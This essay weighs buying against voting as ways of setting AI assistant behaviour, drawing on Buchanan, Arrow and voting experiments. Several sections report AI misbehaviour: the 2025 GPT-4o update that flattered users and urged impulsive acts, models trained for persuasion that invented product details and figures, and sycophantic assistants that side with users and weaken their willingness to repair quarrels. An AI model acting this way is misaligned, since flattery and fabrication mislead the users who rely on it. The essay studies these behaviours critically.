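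This uncertainty can lead a voter to abandon her favourite. In the plurality vote among the hundred users, the 35 who like the warm style best got the blunt style, which they like least. If all 35 had voted for the cautious style, their second choice, it would have won by 55 to 45. But a voter who switches alone gains nothing, so each has to guess what the others will do. A buyer who finds all three styles on sale can take the one she likes.

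Buchanan also expected buyers to take more care, because a buyer alone bears the consequences of a mistake. Someone who doesn't vote still gets a result. In *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock remark that a consumer who never goes to market, by contrast, will starve unless she hires a professional shopper. They expected some voters to abstain and others to vote without weighing the options carefully, partly because a voter finds it hard to estimate how much she herself will gain or lose.

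The same chapter qualifies the contrast slightly. Groups vote repeatedly, so members can promise support on one issue in return for support on another, and each agreement makes the outcome easier to predict. That is plausible in a parliament, where the same people meet every week, but much less so in an online poll of strangers.

### The chance of casting the deciding vote

Suppose a provider lets its users vote between two defaults, and one user knows that a million others will take part. Her vote decides the result only if the others split exactly in half. If each of n other people votes for the first option with probability q, independently of the rest, the chance of a tie is

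C(n, n/2) × q^(n/2) × (1 − q)^(n/2),

where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to pick half of the n voters. For large n this is very close to

√(2/(πn)) × (4q(1 − q))^(n/2).

When q is 0.5, the second factor equals 1 and the first is about 0.0008, so the chance of a tie is about 1 in 1,250. When q is 0.51, 4q(1 − q) is 0.9996, which is about 10^−87 when raised to the power of 500,000, and the chance of a tie drops to about 10^−90. The drop is steep because the leading side's expected total is now 510,000 votes, and its actual total typically differs from that by only about 500.

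Nobody knows q that precisely, however. If the user thinks it could equally well be anything from 0.45 to 0.55, her chance of deciding the vote is about 1 in 100,000. Buchanan suggested that a voter's uncertainty may not be calculable in this way, because nobody can predict what other people will do if their choices are real. The calculation partly supports him, since a change of one percentage point in q turns a small chance into practically none, though every plausible estimate of her chance is small.

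### Why a voter may stay ignorant

Suppose one of two defaults is worth 100 more to a user than the other. She could find out which with an evening of research, which would take time and effort worth 10 to her. Without the research, she would guess and be right half the time. If she is buying for herself, the research raises her expected benefit by 50, so it is well worth doing. If she is one of a million voters, her vote has at most about a 1 in 1,250 chance of deciding the result, so the research raises her expected benefit by at most 0.04 and is not worth doing.

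Economists call it rational ignorance when voters don't study their options because one vote is unlikely to change the result. This is rational for each voter, but the group may lose a great deal if everyone reasons this way. The explanation assumes that people vote to affect the result, whereas some vote to express their values and may not care about the odds of changing it.

Voters can avoid much of the research by following a party, a consumer association or an expert they trust, just as buyers rely on reviews. But they still have to decide whom to trust, and they have as little reason to do that carefully as to do the research themselves.

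Another reply is to let a small group study the question and deliberate. On a randomly chosen panel of 101 people, each member has about an 8% chance of casting the deciding vote if each of the others is equally likely to vote either way. The evening's research is then worth about 4 to her, a hundred times as much as in the mass vote but still less than the 10 it costs. So the organisers would have to pay her for her time or provide the information as part of the meeting.

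There are also limits to how carefully buyers choose. Few people spend long researching a free app, for example. Buchanan added that a buyer who weighs the drawbacks of a choice precisely may still weigh the wrong ones from society's point of view, since she has no need to include harm to other people.

### What a buyer of AI can find out

Knowing for certain which option one will get is of little use without knowing what it does. Buchanan set this problem aside by assuming, to simplify, that buyers and voters know equally much, but he gave two reasons why buyers probably know more: they choose more continuously, and they need less knowledge to compare the alternatives. Both reasons apply well to an assistant's tone, since a user talks to her assistant every day and can compare two assistants in an afternoon.

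They apply less well to an assistant's values, which she cannot inspect before signing up. The trained parameters are billions of numbers, and reading them would not tell her how the model will handle a question about her illness. She has to try the model to find out. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer once and a bad one the next time. A short trial therefore easily misses a rare fault. If an assistant gives dangerous advice in one answer out of 1,000, someone who tests it with 50 questions has a 95% chance of seeing no dangerous advice.

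Some faults stay hidden even after years of use. Economists call a product a "credence good" if buyers cannot judge its quality even after using it. Car repairs are a common example, because a driver whose car now works can't tell whether it needed all the new parts. A user will notice that her assistant is curt, but may never learn that its tax advice cost her money or that it describes one party's policies slightly more kindly than another's. A voter choosing a shared default would not know these things either. Buchanan's assumption of equal knowledge may therefore be roughly right for such behaviour, but only because both know very little.

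### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Many users had liked it in testing, but the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update as noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

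The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought that user feedback had probably made the problem worse, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

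OpenAI's standard tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. It also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version. It had not announced the update prominently, because it expected the change to be subtle.

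The thumbs-up ratings worked rather like votes. A user who approved a flattering answer to her own question also helped, very slightly, to set the default for everyone else. She had no reason to think about that effect, and she gave her rating before she could see whether the answer would later harm her. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, admits that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

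The users in the trial were closer to buyers trying out a product, and they didn't detect the problem either. OpenAI published no figures from the trial, so outsiders can't tell how strongly the users preferred the new version. The quick rollback shows that a company can recognise an obvious fault soon after release. A model that flattered people only a little more than before might well have stayed in use.

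### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

Four months later, many paying users lost GPT-4o when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed several older models from ChatGPT. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, pointed out that consumers had no notice period. The old models disappeared from an account as soon as it received GPT-5, and saved conversations opened in the new model. Enterprise and Edu subscribers, however, could keep the old models for 60 days, according to VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more*. Developers also kept access to them through OpenAI's programming interface (API).

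GPT-5 also gave users less say over which model answered them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes a "router" that sends each question to either a fast model or a slower one that reasons for longer. The router broke for part of the first day. In a post reproduced by Willison (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", and he promised to make it clearer which model was answering. Until he explained this, disappointed subscribers could not tell whether GPT-5 was a poor product or the router was broken.

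*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) is a study of 1,482 posts from the protest that followed GPT-4o's removal. Some people had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and had built their work around its answers, and they felt that this effort had been wiped out. About 27% of the posts expressed an emotional attachment to the model. Since all the posts come from the protest, they show why some people objected but not how many users agreed.

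The protest worked temporarily. On 8 August, Altman said that Plus subscribers would get GPT-4o back, and within days it had returned for all paying users. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reports that he pledged to give "plenty of notice" before removing it again. OpenAI (2026) gave that notice on 29 January 2026 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how some people tried to replace it themselves.

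OpenAI justified the retirement by saying that its newer models offered more warmth and more control over tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be hundreds of thousands of people. The figure may understate demand, because Altman had restored the model only for paying users, and OpenAI did not say whether the 0.1% was a share of them or of all users. Those who moved to GPT-5.1, which OpenAI said it had shaped with their feedback, soon had to move again, because OpenAI retired that model from ChatGPT on 11 March, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

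A product can also change while its name stays the same. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time on two settings on 10 January 2026 because users seemed to prefer faster answers. By mistake, it also shortened thinking time on the "Extended" setting, which people choose when they want more thought. Those users got less thinking time than they had asked for until OpenAI corrected the mistake 25 days later, on 4 February.

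These episodes limit Buchanan's claim about certainty, because a subscription buys access to whatever the provider chooses to run next month. The models of competition described earlier assume that providers keep to the rules users signed up for, but OpenAI's customers had no such assurance. With a binding vote, by contrast, nobody knows the result beforehand, but once the group has chosen a default, people can expect it to stay until the next vote.

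A provider could give buyers more certainty by promising to keep a model for a fixed period. OpenAI moved some way towards this in May 2026, when it gave users 30 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice for o3, another older model. Longer promises have a drawback, since the company says retiring old models lets it concentrate on improving the ones most people use.

### Training models to win customers and votes

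Competition may even make hidden qualities worse if it rewards only what people can see when they choose. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this by training two small open-weight language models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users.

The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from politicians' biographies, and posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed them to be persuasive but faithful to the source. For each source, 20 simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, chose between two messages. In one version of the training, the model learned to imitate the messages that most of the audience preferred. In the other, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then compared each trained model with its untrained version on 1,024 new sources per task, and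 had GPT-4o check the messages for deception.

Training with comments gave these results:

| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained version | Messages flagged before training | Messages flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
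| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case did not mention the material. After training, the model praised the case's "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description did not mention silicone. A shopper who reads only the pitch cannot know that the model made this up.

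Deception rose in five of the six rows, but from a low level. In their abstract, El and Zou highlight a 188.6% increase in disinformation, which is the rise from 1.7% to 4.8% in Qwen's social media posts. Qwen misrepresented the product in about four more sales pitches out of 1,024, and its success with customers barely changed. Llama's posts became more popular and contained less disinformation. The checks were also crude. For elections and social media, "disinformation" meant any figure that was missing from the source. This check would flag a true statistic from elsewhere and miss a lie that contained no numbers.

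The simulated audiences are another weakness. They were based on short biographies, some of film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou used profiles listing age, sex, education, income and type of area instead, sales misrepresentation and populist campaign language still increased on average. Election disinformation did not, and the social media results were mixed.

El and Zou also showed real people pairs of pitches by the trained and untrained Llama models. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. Only 38 people made these choices, and El and Zou treated every choice as independent when testing for significance, so the result is less certain than their test suggests. The result also doesn't show that people reward deception, because training raised the share of misleading pitches by only about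 0.3 percentage points, far too little to explain a 12-point lead over the untrained model. Most of the gain must have come from livelier writing or other harmless changes, with some extra deception as a side effect.

The experiment gives no reason to prefer votes to purchases, since invented figures became more common when the models competed for votes. In both settings the audience made a single choice and never found out whether the message was true. El and Zou accept that real people can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication. A customer who expected a silicone case and receives a hard plastic one can return it and leave a bad review, while a voter who catches a candidate inventing a statistic usually has to wait until the next election to vote against them.

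## Do people choose differently as buyers and as voters?

Even someone who knows exactly how two assistants behave might buy one and vote for the other. Buchanan expected this because he thought people rank options differently when they know they are choosing for a group. He suggested that people are more likely to follow their tastes when buying and their values when voting. His example is a man who votes to prohibit alcohol but still visits his bootlegger, and sees no inconsistency.

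Buchanan allowed for exceptions. Buyers also act socially when they think about the wider effects of what they buy, as in a consumers' strike. The people who deleted ChatGPT over OpenAI's military contract acted this way.

### Three reasons to vote differently

People may care more about others when they are choosing for others too. A man who enjoys an assistant that always agrees with him might pick a more candid one for his town, because he is thinking of its teenagers or of people with delusions. Buchanan described this as a widening of the group a person identifies with.

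He thought another reason might matter more. A person may be willing to give something up if the vote binds everyone else too, like the businessman who would put up billboards but vote to ban them. Suppose 100 people are competing for jobs, and each can buy an assistant that exaggerates her experience. Using it is worth 5 to her whatever the others do, and leaves each of the other 99 applicants 0.1 worse off. Each applicant does better by buying it, but if they all do, each gains 5 and loses 9.9, so everyone is 4.9 worse off than if nobody had. A selfish applicant would therefore buy the assistant and also vote to ban it, without any change in her preferences.

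The economist Geoffrey Brennan and the philosopher Loren Lomasky developed a third explanation in *Democracy and Decision* (1993). They argued that people vote partly to express a view, which gives them some satisfaction whether or not their side wins. Brennan and Buchanan had earlier compared voters to sports fans, who cheer to show loyalty rather than to make their team win. Because one vote rarely decides an election, a voter can express a moral view with little risk of making herself worse off.

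Gordon Tullock illustrated this in 1971 with a person who would not give $100 to charity. She then votes on whether to tax everyone $100 and give the money to the same charity. Suppose voting yes gives her satisfaction worth $1. Her vote costs her $100 only if it decides the result, so if the chance of that is below 1 in 100, the expected cost is less than $1 and she votes yes. If everyone reasons like this, the tax passes, although none would have given the money alone. Economists call this the low-cost theory of expressive voting.

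However, she might vote the same way because she cares about the charity. If there are 1,000 taxpayers, a deciding vote costs her $100 and sends the charity $100,000, whereas her own donation would send only $100. She could sincerely think that the larger sum is worth giving up $100 for and the smaller one is not. In *Experimental Evidence on Expressive Voting*, a review of laboratory studies, Tyran and Wagner (2016) report this objection to comparing the two choices directly. They also warn against equating moral votes with expressive ones, since a committed altruist would vote for the donation even if she knew her vote would decide the result.

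### Public support and private giving

Eggs are a well-known case of people voting one way and buying another. In 2008, about 63% of Californian voters approved Proposition 2, which required farmers to give hens enough room to spread their wings, when most eggs on sale came from caged hens. The comparison is inexact because someone who buys many eggs counts for more in sales than in an election. A shopper may have thought that paying extra for one box would do little for hens, while a law would change conditions on every farm.

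Norwood, Tonsor and Lusk (2019), in *I Will Give You My Vote but Not My Money*, gave more than 3,500 people hypothetical scenarios in which each person could donate to a cause, support government action on it, or both. Most chose a combination. According to *Putting Your Money Where Your Political Mouth Is*, a summary from the Agricultural & Applied Economics Association, between 10% and 25% of Americans approved of public action but were unwilling to donate.

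So the gap exists, but only for a minority of people. It might be larger with real money, because promising a hypothetical donation costs nothing. The survey also compared laws with donations, which differ from purchases because a donor gets no product in return. The survey results don't explain why people gave different answers. Someone who refuses to donate alone but supports a tax may be expressing a view at little cost to themselves, or may be willing to pay only if everyone else does too.

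### Does a smaller chance of deciding make voters more generous?

Of the three explanations, only the low-cost theory predicts that people will vote morally less often as their chance of deciding the result rises, because a moral vote is then more likely to leave them worse off. Researchers can test this in a laboratory by asking people to vote for either a moral option or a selfish one and varying that chance.

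In *Moral Bias in Large Elections*, Feddersen, Gailmard and Sandroni (2009) found the predicted pattern among 104 participants. Those who could vote earned more if option B won. Option A gave the group a larger and more equally divided total, and it benefited those who could not vote. Voting for either option cost a small amount, and abstaining was free. One randomly chosen voter then decided for the whole group, so each voter knew her chance of deciding, which ranged from 9% to 100% depending on how many people could vote.

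When the chance was lower, a larger share of the votes went to the ethical option, though still fewer than half. Part of this shift came from people abstaining, since votes for the selfish option fell faster than votes for the ethical one rose. Tyran and Wagner add that the random draw may have encouraged ethical choices, because the person drawn is fully responsible for the result. In an ordinary election, each voter can tell herself that the result would have been the same without her.

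An earlier experiment, Tyran's (2004) *Voting when money and morals conflict*, came out differently. Tyran gave each of 220 people about $10 and had them vote in groups of 10 or 30 on donating the money to charity. If enough people voted yes, everyone in the group had to donate. In a second version, only those who had voted yes had to donate, so a yes vote was expensive whenever the proposal passed. Tyran varied the required share of yes votes from 1% to 99% and asked people how they expected the others to vote.

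If the proposal needs half the votes, someone who expects 10% support and someone who expects 90% can both be fairly sure their vote will not matter. The low-cost theory predicts that both will feel freer to vote yes than someone who expects a close result. Instead, people were more likely to vote yes the more support they expected. Tyran and Wagner call this bandwagon voting, in which people like to be on the winning side. The causation may partly run the other way, because people who want to donate may assume that others do too. The working-paper version, Tyran (2002), *Voting when Money and Morals Conflict*, concluded that expressive voting was common even though the low-cost theory failed to explain it.

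The review also describes a study of 418 people by Bischoff and Egbert (2013), who told voters how much support earlier proposals had received. They found evidence of several motives. People were more likely to vote for a charity if they considered it important, if it was popular, or if they thought their own vote was unlikely to decide the result. In another experiment, Fischer (1996) asked 82 students whether a prize of 200 Australian dollars should go to charity, and 62 students gave the same answer under every voting rule he tried. Having no chance of deciding the result made a statistically significant difference only among the other 20.

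Tyran and Wagner judge the evidence for the low-cost theory to be mixed. A later experiment, *Expressive voting and political ideology in a laboratory democracy* (Wiese and Jong-A-Pin, 2017), varied the size of the electorate and also reported mixed results. The experiments give fairly good evidence that some people vote against their financial interest, but they don't establish that people do so mainly because one vote is unlikely to change the result. They also compare votes with other votes, or with individual decisions about money, so none directly tests whether people apply different standards when they buy and when they vote.

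### Do markets weaken moral restraint?

The difference could also come from the buyer's side, if trading makes people less careful about harm to others. The economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested this in *Morals and Markets* (2013). Participants could save a laboratory mouse or take money and let it die. When they decided alone, 46% let the mouse die for €10. In a market where a buyer and a seller bargained over how to divide €20, 72% of sellers accepted €10 or less to let the mouse die. In a larger market with several buyers and sellers, 76% did.

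Critics of this comparison point out that the two settings differed in more than the presence of a market. People who decided alone chose once, whereas traders had several rounds in which to give way. In the larger market, a seller who refused might also expect someone else to make the trade, so her refusal could seem pointless. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir later separated the effects of the market and repetition. They concluded that people's restraint had weakened because they made the choice repeatedly, not because they traded.

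Their result is a good reason to doubt that markets in themselves corrupt people. It is less reassuring about AI assistants, which people use repeatedly. A user who at first refuses to have an assistant write a misleading message may not refuse the twentieth time. Any comparison of buyers with voters needs to allow for this, because people vote once every few years but make several decisions a day when using an assistant.

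### Assistants that take the user's side

Sycophancy is a promising place to look for a difference between tastes and values, since people may enjoy flattery and still disapprove of it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common it is by giving 11 language models questions from people seeking advice. The models endorsed what the user had done 49% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other forum members had judged every poster to be at fault, but the models on average took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

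The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a quarrel where the forum had blamed the author, and read an AI-written reply that either supported or criticised them. One also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether people believed a human or an AI had written it. In the third, people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with an assistant over eight rounds of messages. They then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour.

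The table shows how much the sycophantic version changed the average answer on a seven-point scale, compared with the critical version:

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, stated author varied | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

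People still preferred the version that had this effect, rating its answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they trusted its abilities 8% more and its morals 9% more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. A warm tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. People trusted a reply less if they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

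The researchers measured willingness to apologise rather than actual apologies, but they also asked participants to draft a message to the other person in the quarrel. About 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault in the message, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. The other person took no part in the conversation with the assistant, so the missing apology is an external effect. In the live chat, however, no outsider had judged who was to blame, so some participants may not have owed anyone an apology.

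The comparison also exaggerates the choice that users face. The live chat in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint) used two assistants. One was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The researchers explain that they did not include a balanced assistant because people often took neutral replies as approval. A user who prefers support to condemnation might still prefer an assistant that says which parts of her behaviour were fair and which were not.

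Cheng and colleagues think market forces alone are unlikely to fix sycophancy, because developers have little reason to remove something that brings users back. That seems plausible, but the participants paid nothing and each saw only one assistant, so they never had to choose between a candid assistant and a flattering one, as buyers might. The experiments show that sycophancy raises ratings after a single conversation, but not whether people would renew their subscriptions after relying on a sycophantic assistant for a year and quarrelling with more of their friends as a result.

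### What people say AI should do

People sound more demanding when researchers ask them how an assistant should behave in general. The public's principles for Anthropic's model emphasize objectivity, and the criteria from OpenAI's consultation included giving both sides of a policy question. An assistant that sides with one person in a quarrel after hearing only that person's account would do badly by either standard.

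People surveyed do not always favour restraint, though. Those OpenAI consulted were less cautious than the company about erotica and targeted political content. This is the opposite of what one would expect if people applied stricter values whenever they spoke for the public. But they may have been expressing a value, adults' freedom to choose, rather than a personal taste.

The contrast between the surveys and the sycophancy experiments also doesn't prove that people want one thing in principle and another in practice. Different people answered different questions about different situations, and nobody in the surveys was in the middle of a quarrel. More importantly, participants in the experiments may have wanted an objective adviser and believed they had one. They described the sycophantic assistant as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and Cheng and colleagues found that they mentioned objectivity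 about as often whichever assistant they had used.

If so, this is the problem that buyers of credence goods face, and a vote would not solve it, because voters who judged the two assistants by trying them would make the same mistake. The preprint suggests that people might change their preference once they can see the sycophancy, much as they lose trust in a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere. The researchers left this for future work.

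### An experiment on the same people

None of these studies had the same people make the same choice about AI both as buyers and as voters. A researcher could do this with two equally capable and equally priced versions of an assistant, one candid and one sycophantic. Each participant would try both for a week and then make four choices, knowing that the researcher would carry out one of them at random. Each participant would then use the resulting version for a month and pay for it out of the fee they receive for taking part.

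| Choice | Who gets the chosen version | Chance that her choice counts, if the researcher carries out this one |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Herself | 100% |
| Decision for strangers | Herself and 19 people she will never meet | 100% |
| Decision for colleagues | Herself and 19 people she works with | 100% |
| Decision by lot | Herself and 19 people she will never meet | 5% |

If she buys the sycophantic version but picks the candid one for herself and 19 strangers, she is probably thinking of their interests, because strangers' assistants cannot affect her. Colleagues' assistants can affect her, for instance by persuading a colleague that he need not apologise to her. If she picks the candid version only when it also binds her colleagues, she may be accepting a limit on herself in return for a limit on them, though she may just care more about people she knows. If she picks it for strangers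 only when her choice has a 5% chance of counting, the low-cost theory is the most likely explanation. The researcher could add an ordinary majority vote among the 20 to see whether people behave differently when they share responsibility.

Someone who has just bought the sycophantic version may also vote for it in order to appear consistent, so the researcher should vary whether people buy or vote first. People may also answer carelessly when their choice is unlikely to count, which could look like a change of values. Shayo and Harel (2012) dealt with this in a voting experiment by adding an option that paid the deciding voter the same as another option but left the other voters worse off. The researcher could similarly add a third assistant that is plainly worse than both of the others, and check how often people pick it. Telling half the participants beforehand what sycophancy does to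 people in a quarrel would show how much of the gap between purchases and votes comes from ignorance.

### Two readings of a gap

Suppose such an experiment found that many people buy the sycophantic assistant but vote for the candid one. A supporter of voting could say that their votes reflect their more considered view. Someone voting on a default is probably not angry with her sister at that moment, and she can think about how she wants to handle quarrels over the coming year. She may also know that flattery will tempt her, and vote to remove the temptation.

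A sceptic could reply that the user voted for candour because she gave up nothing by doing so. Buchanan himself warned that a voter who seems public-spirited may simply not have weighed the drawbacks, and he thought it very hard to tell the two apart. Tyran and Wagner give the example of the 2016 British referendum on leaving the European Union. Many people expected Leave to lose, and some who had voted for it in protest said afterwards that they would have voted Remain if they had known Leave could win. A user who votes for a candid default may similarly regret it when the assistant first tells her she was in the wrong.

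She might regret the advice now and be glad of it a month later, so her regret would not settle the matter either. A provider would learn more from what people do after they have lived with the result. Suppose 70 of 100 users vote for a candid default, and 40 of those 70 then switch their own assistants back to the sycophantic version. Those 40 may have voted without thinking, or wanted candour for everyone except themselves. If the provider had first asked users to vote on a candid version that nobody could switch off, it would have a better idea of how many were willing to live with it.

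## Does Arrow's impossibility theorem apply to markets?

When the hundred users voted on the styles two at a time, blunt beat warm, warm beat cautious and cautious beat blunt. A different voting rule would have avoided this circle but created another problem. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet five conditions that each look reasonable. He thought the theorem applied to markets as well as votes, but Buchanan disagreed.

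### The five conditions

Arrow was looking for a rule that takes everyone's ranking of the options and produces a social ordering, which is a complete and consistent ranking for the group as a whole. Le Breton and Weymark (2002), in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, survey what economists have since learned about his conditions:

- Social ordering: the rule ranks every pair of options, allowing ties, and the ranking is transitive, like each person's own.
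- Unrestricted preferences: the rule works whatever rankings people have.
- Pareto: if everyone prefers A to B, the rule puts A above B.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the social ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B, and not on where anyone places C.
- No dictator: there is nobody whose preference between two options always prevails, whatever everyone else wants.

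Majority rule meets all five with two options. With three, it can fail to produce an ordering, as it did for the hundred users. The Borda count always produces an ordering, but it violates independence. When ten raters in the earlier example moved the cautious answer above the warm one, the blunt answer overtook the warm one, although nobody had changed how she ranked the blunt and warm answers. Maskin (2024), in *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, argues that independence is unjustifiably strong and that the impossibility disappears if the condition is suitably modified.

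Another way to avoid Arrow's result is to restrict the preferences people may have. Suppose users see the styles as points on a line, with warm between blunt and cautious, so that anyone who likes one end best likes the other end least. The 20 who like the cautious style best would then rank warm second and blunt last. Warm would beat blunt by 55 to 45 and cautious by 80 to 20. Cautious would beat blunt by 55 to 45, so there would be no circle. The Scottish economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority rule always yields an ordering for such preferences if the number of voters is odd. (With an even number, ties can be inconsistent.) But a rule that works only for some preferences doesn't meet Arrow's second condition.

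### How the proof finds a dictator

A group is decisive for A over B if the rule puts A above B whenever everyone in the group prefers A, whatever the others think. The proof shows that under any rule that meets the first four conditions, one person must be decisive for every pair of options.

1. Power over one pair spreads to every pair. Suppose a group can get A placed above B when everyone else prefers B. Let its members rank A first, B second and C third, and let everyone else put B above both A and C. The rule puts A above B because the group wants it, and B above C because everyone does, so it must put A above C. The argument assumes nothing about how outsiders rank A against C, and by independence nobody's opinion of B can affect that ranking. The group is therefore decisive for A over C. Similar steps make it decisive for all other pairs.

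2. Every decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller one. Suppose that 65 of the hundred users are decisive, namely the 45 who like the blunt style best and the 20 who like the cautious style best. All 65 prefer blunt to warm, so the rule puts blunt above warm. If it also puts cautious above warm, the 20 have got their way against the other 80, and by step 1 they are decisive for everything. If it doesn't, then warm is at least level with cautious and blunt is above warm, so blunt is above cautious. Only the 45 want that, so they are decisive.

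3. By the Pareto condition, all hundred users together are decisive. Because the rule must work for any set of rankings, step 2 applies to every decisive group. It can therefore be repeated until the group has only one member, who is a dictator.

Majority rule fails at step 2. The 65 get their way on blunt against warm, but neither the 20 nor the 45 can prevail against everyone else, so the result is a circular ranking.

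### Does a market make a collective choice?

Arrow's proof does not refer to ballots or prices. *The Austrians and the Arrow Impossibility Theorem* (Denis, 2017) quotes the passage in which Arrow set aside the difference between voting and the market and treated both as special cases of collective choice.

Buchanan objected in *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets* (Buchanan, 1954) that only individuals can be rational, and that asking whether a group is rational treats it as if it had a mind of its own. Both voting and the market, he wrote, rest on a philosophy "which presumes no social utility". DBx (2017), in *Quotation of the Day…*, concludes from this that democracy exists to give each person a say, since there is no "will of the people" to discover.

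In Buchanan's account, each buyer in a market chooses for herself rather than taking part in a collective decision, so market choice is exactly as consistent as the individual choices that make it up. If 45 of a hundred people buy the blunt assistant and 35 buy the warm one, nobody has claimed that blunt is better than warm for the whole group.

Buchanan also defended the circles that majorities produce. He thought majority rule acceptable in a free society because majorities are temporary. In a circle, whichever style the hundred users adopt, a majority can later replace it. Every group may get its worst option at some point, but none is stuck with it. If 51 users had identical rankings, there would be no circle, and those 51 could win every vote.

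His defence depends on people being able to reopen the question. Boettke and Leeson, in *Hayek, Arrow, and the Problems of Democratic Decision-Making*, describe three councillors who must choose between a park, a parking garage and a school for a vacant lot. Each option would lose a majority vote to one of the others. If the council compares two options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. Once the council has built the school, a new majority can't easily replace it with a garage, so whoever set the order of the votes in effect made the decision.

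Denis objects instead that a social ordering would not freeze decisions either. It ranks what is possible today, and people can choose again tomorrow when they know more or want something else. That is true, but if their preferences stay the same, the same option will keep winning, and Buchanan feared a permanent majority.

Arrow replied in the 1963 edition of his book. He said that by collective rationality he had meant only that the choices a society would make, given people's preferences, fit together as an ordering. This doesn't require the society to have a mind. He then argued that since the market satisfies independence, it must violate another condition, and that this was clearly collective rationality. (His footnote cited Buchanan's August article, which Denis takes to be a slip because that article doesn't criticise the theorem.)

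Arrow answers the complaint about group minds with his definition. But his conclusion that the market violates collective rationality doesn't contradict Buchanan, who agreed that a market produces no social ordering and saw no reason it should.

### Planners, prices and Arrow's conditions

The Austrian-school economists Boettke and Leeson use Buchanan's argument to criticise market socialism, which combines public ownership of industry with some competition. They argue that a planner who wants to maximise social welfare needs a social ranking of outcomes, and Arrow showed that no satisfactory ranking exists. Buyers and sellers can trade without one. Boettke and Leeson compare this to Friedrich Hayek's earlier argument that a single economic plan requires people to agree on how important every need is, which free people never do. They conclude that, unlike a market, a coherent plan needs a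 dictator.

Denis replies that they have misread the theorem. It rules out any procedure, planned or not, that always turns people's rankings into an ordering and also meets the other conditions. It doesn't show that planning is impossible, and many planned economies have existed. He adds that when people act in their own interests in a market, they make a collective decision without intending to, because the resulting allocation of resources affects them all.

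Denis is right that a market has a collective result, but it doesn't follow that the result is a ranking. He treats the market as a procedure that ranks all possible outcomes, but people see only one outcome at the end of a day's trading. Boettke and Leeson's contrast between planning and markets has a related weakness, since a planner could also pick an allocation without ranking all the others. The theorem separates procedures that rank outcomes from procedures that only select one, which is a different distinction from the one between planning and markets.

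After rejecting the Austrian argument, Denis suggests a better one. Arrow's proof uses only rankings, but a market receives offers of money. If one person offers £5 for the last unit of a good and another offers £6, the market compares the offers and the second person gets the good. Amounts of money cannot form a circle, so the proof would no longer work. Denis presents this as speculation and lists several difficulties. The market might still violate one of the other conditions, as the Borda count does, and any vote that lets people spend a limited budget of votes would escape the proof for the same reason.

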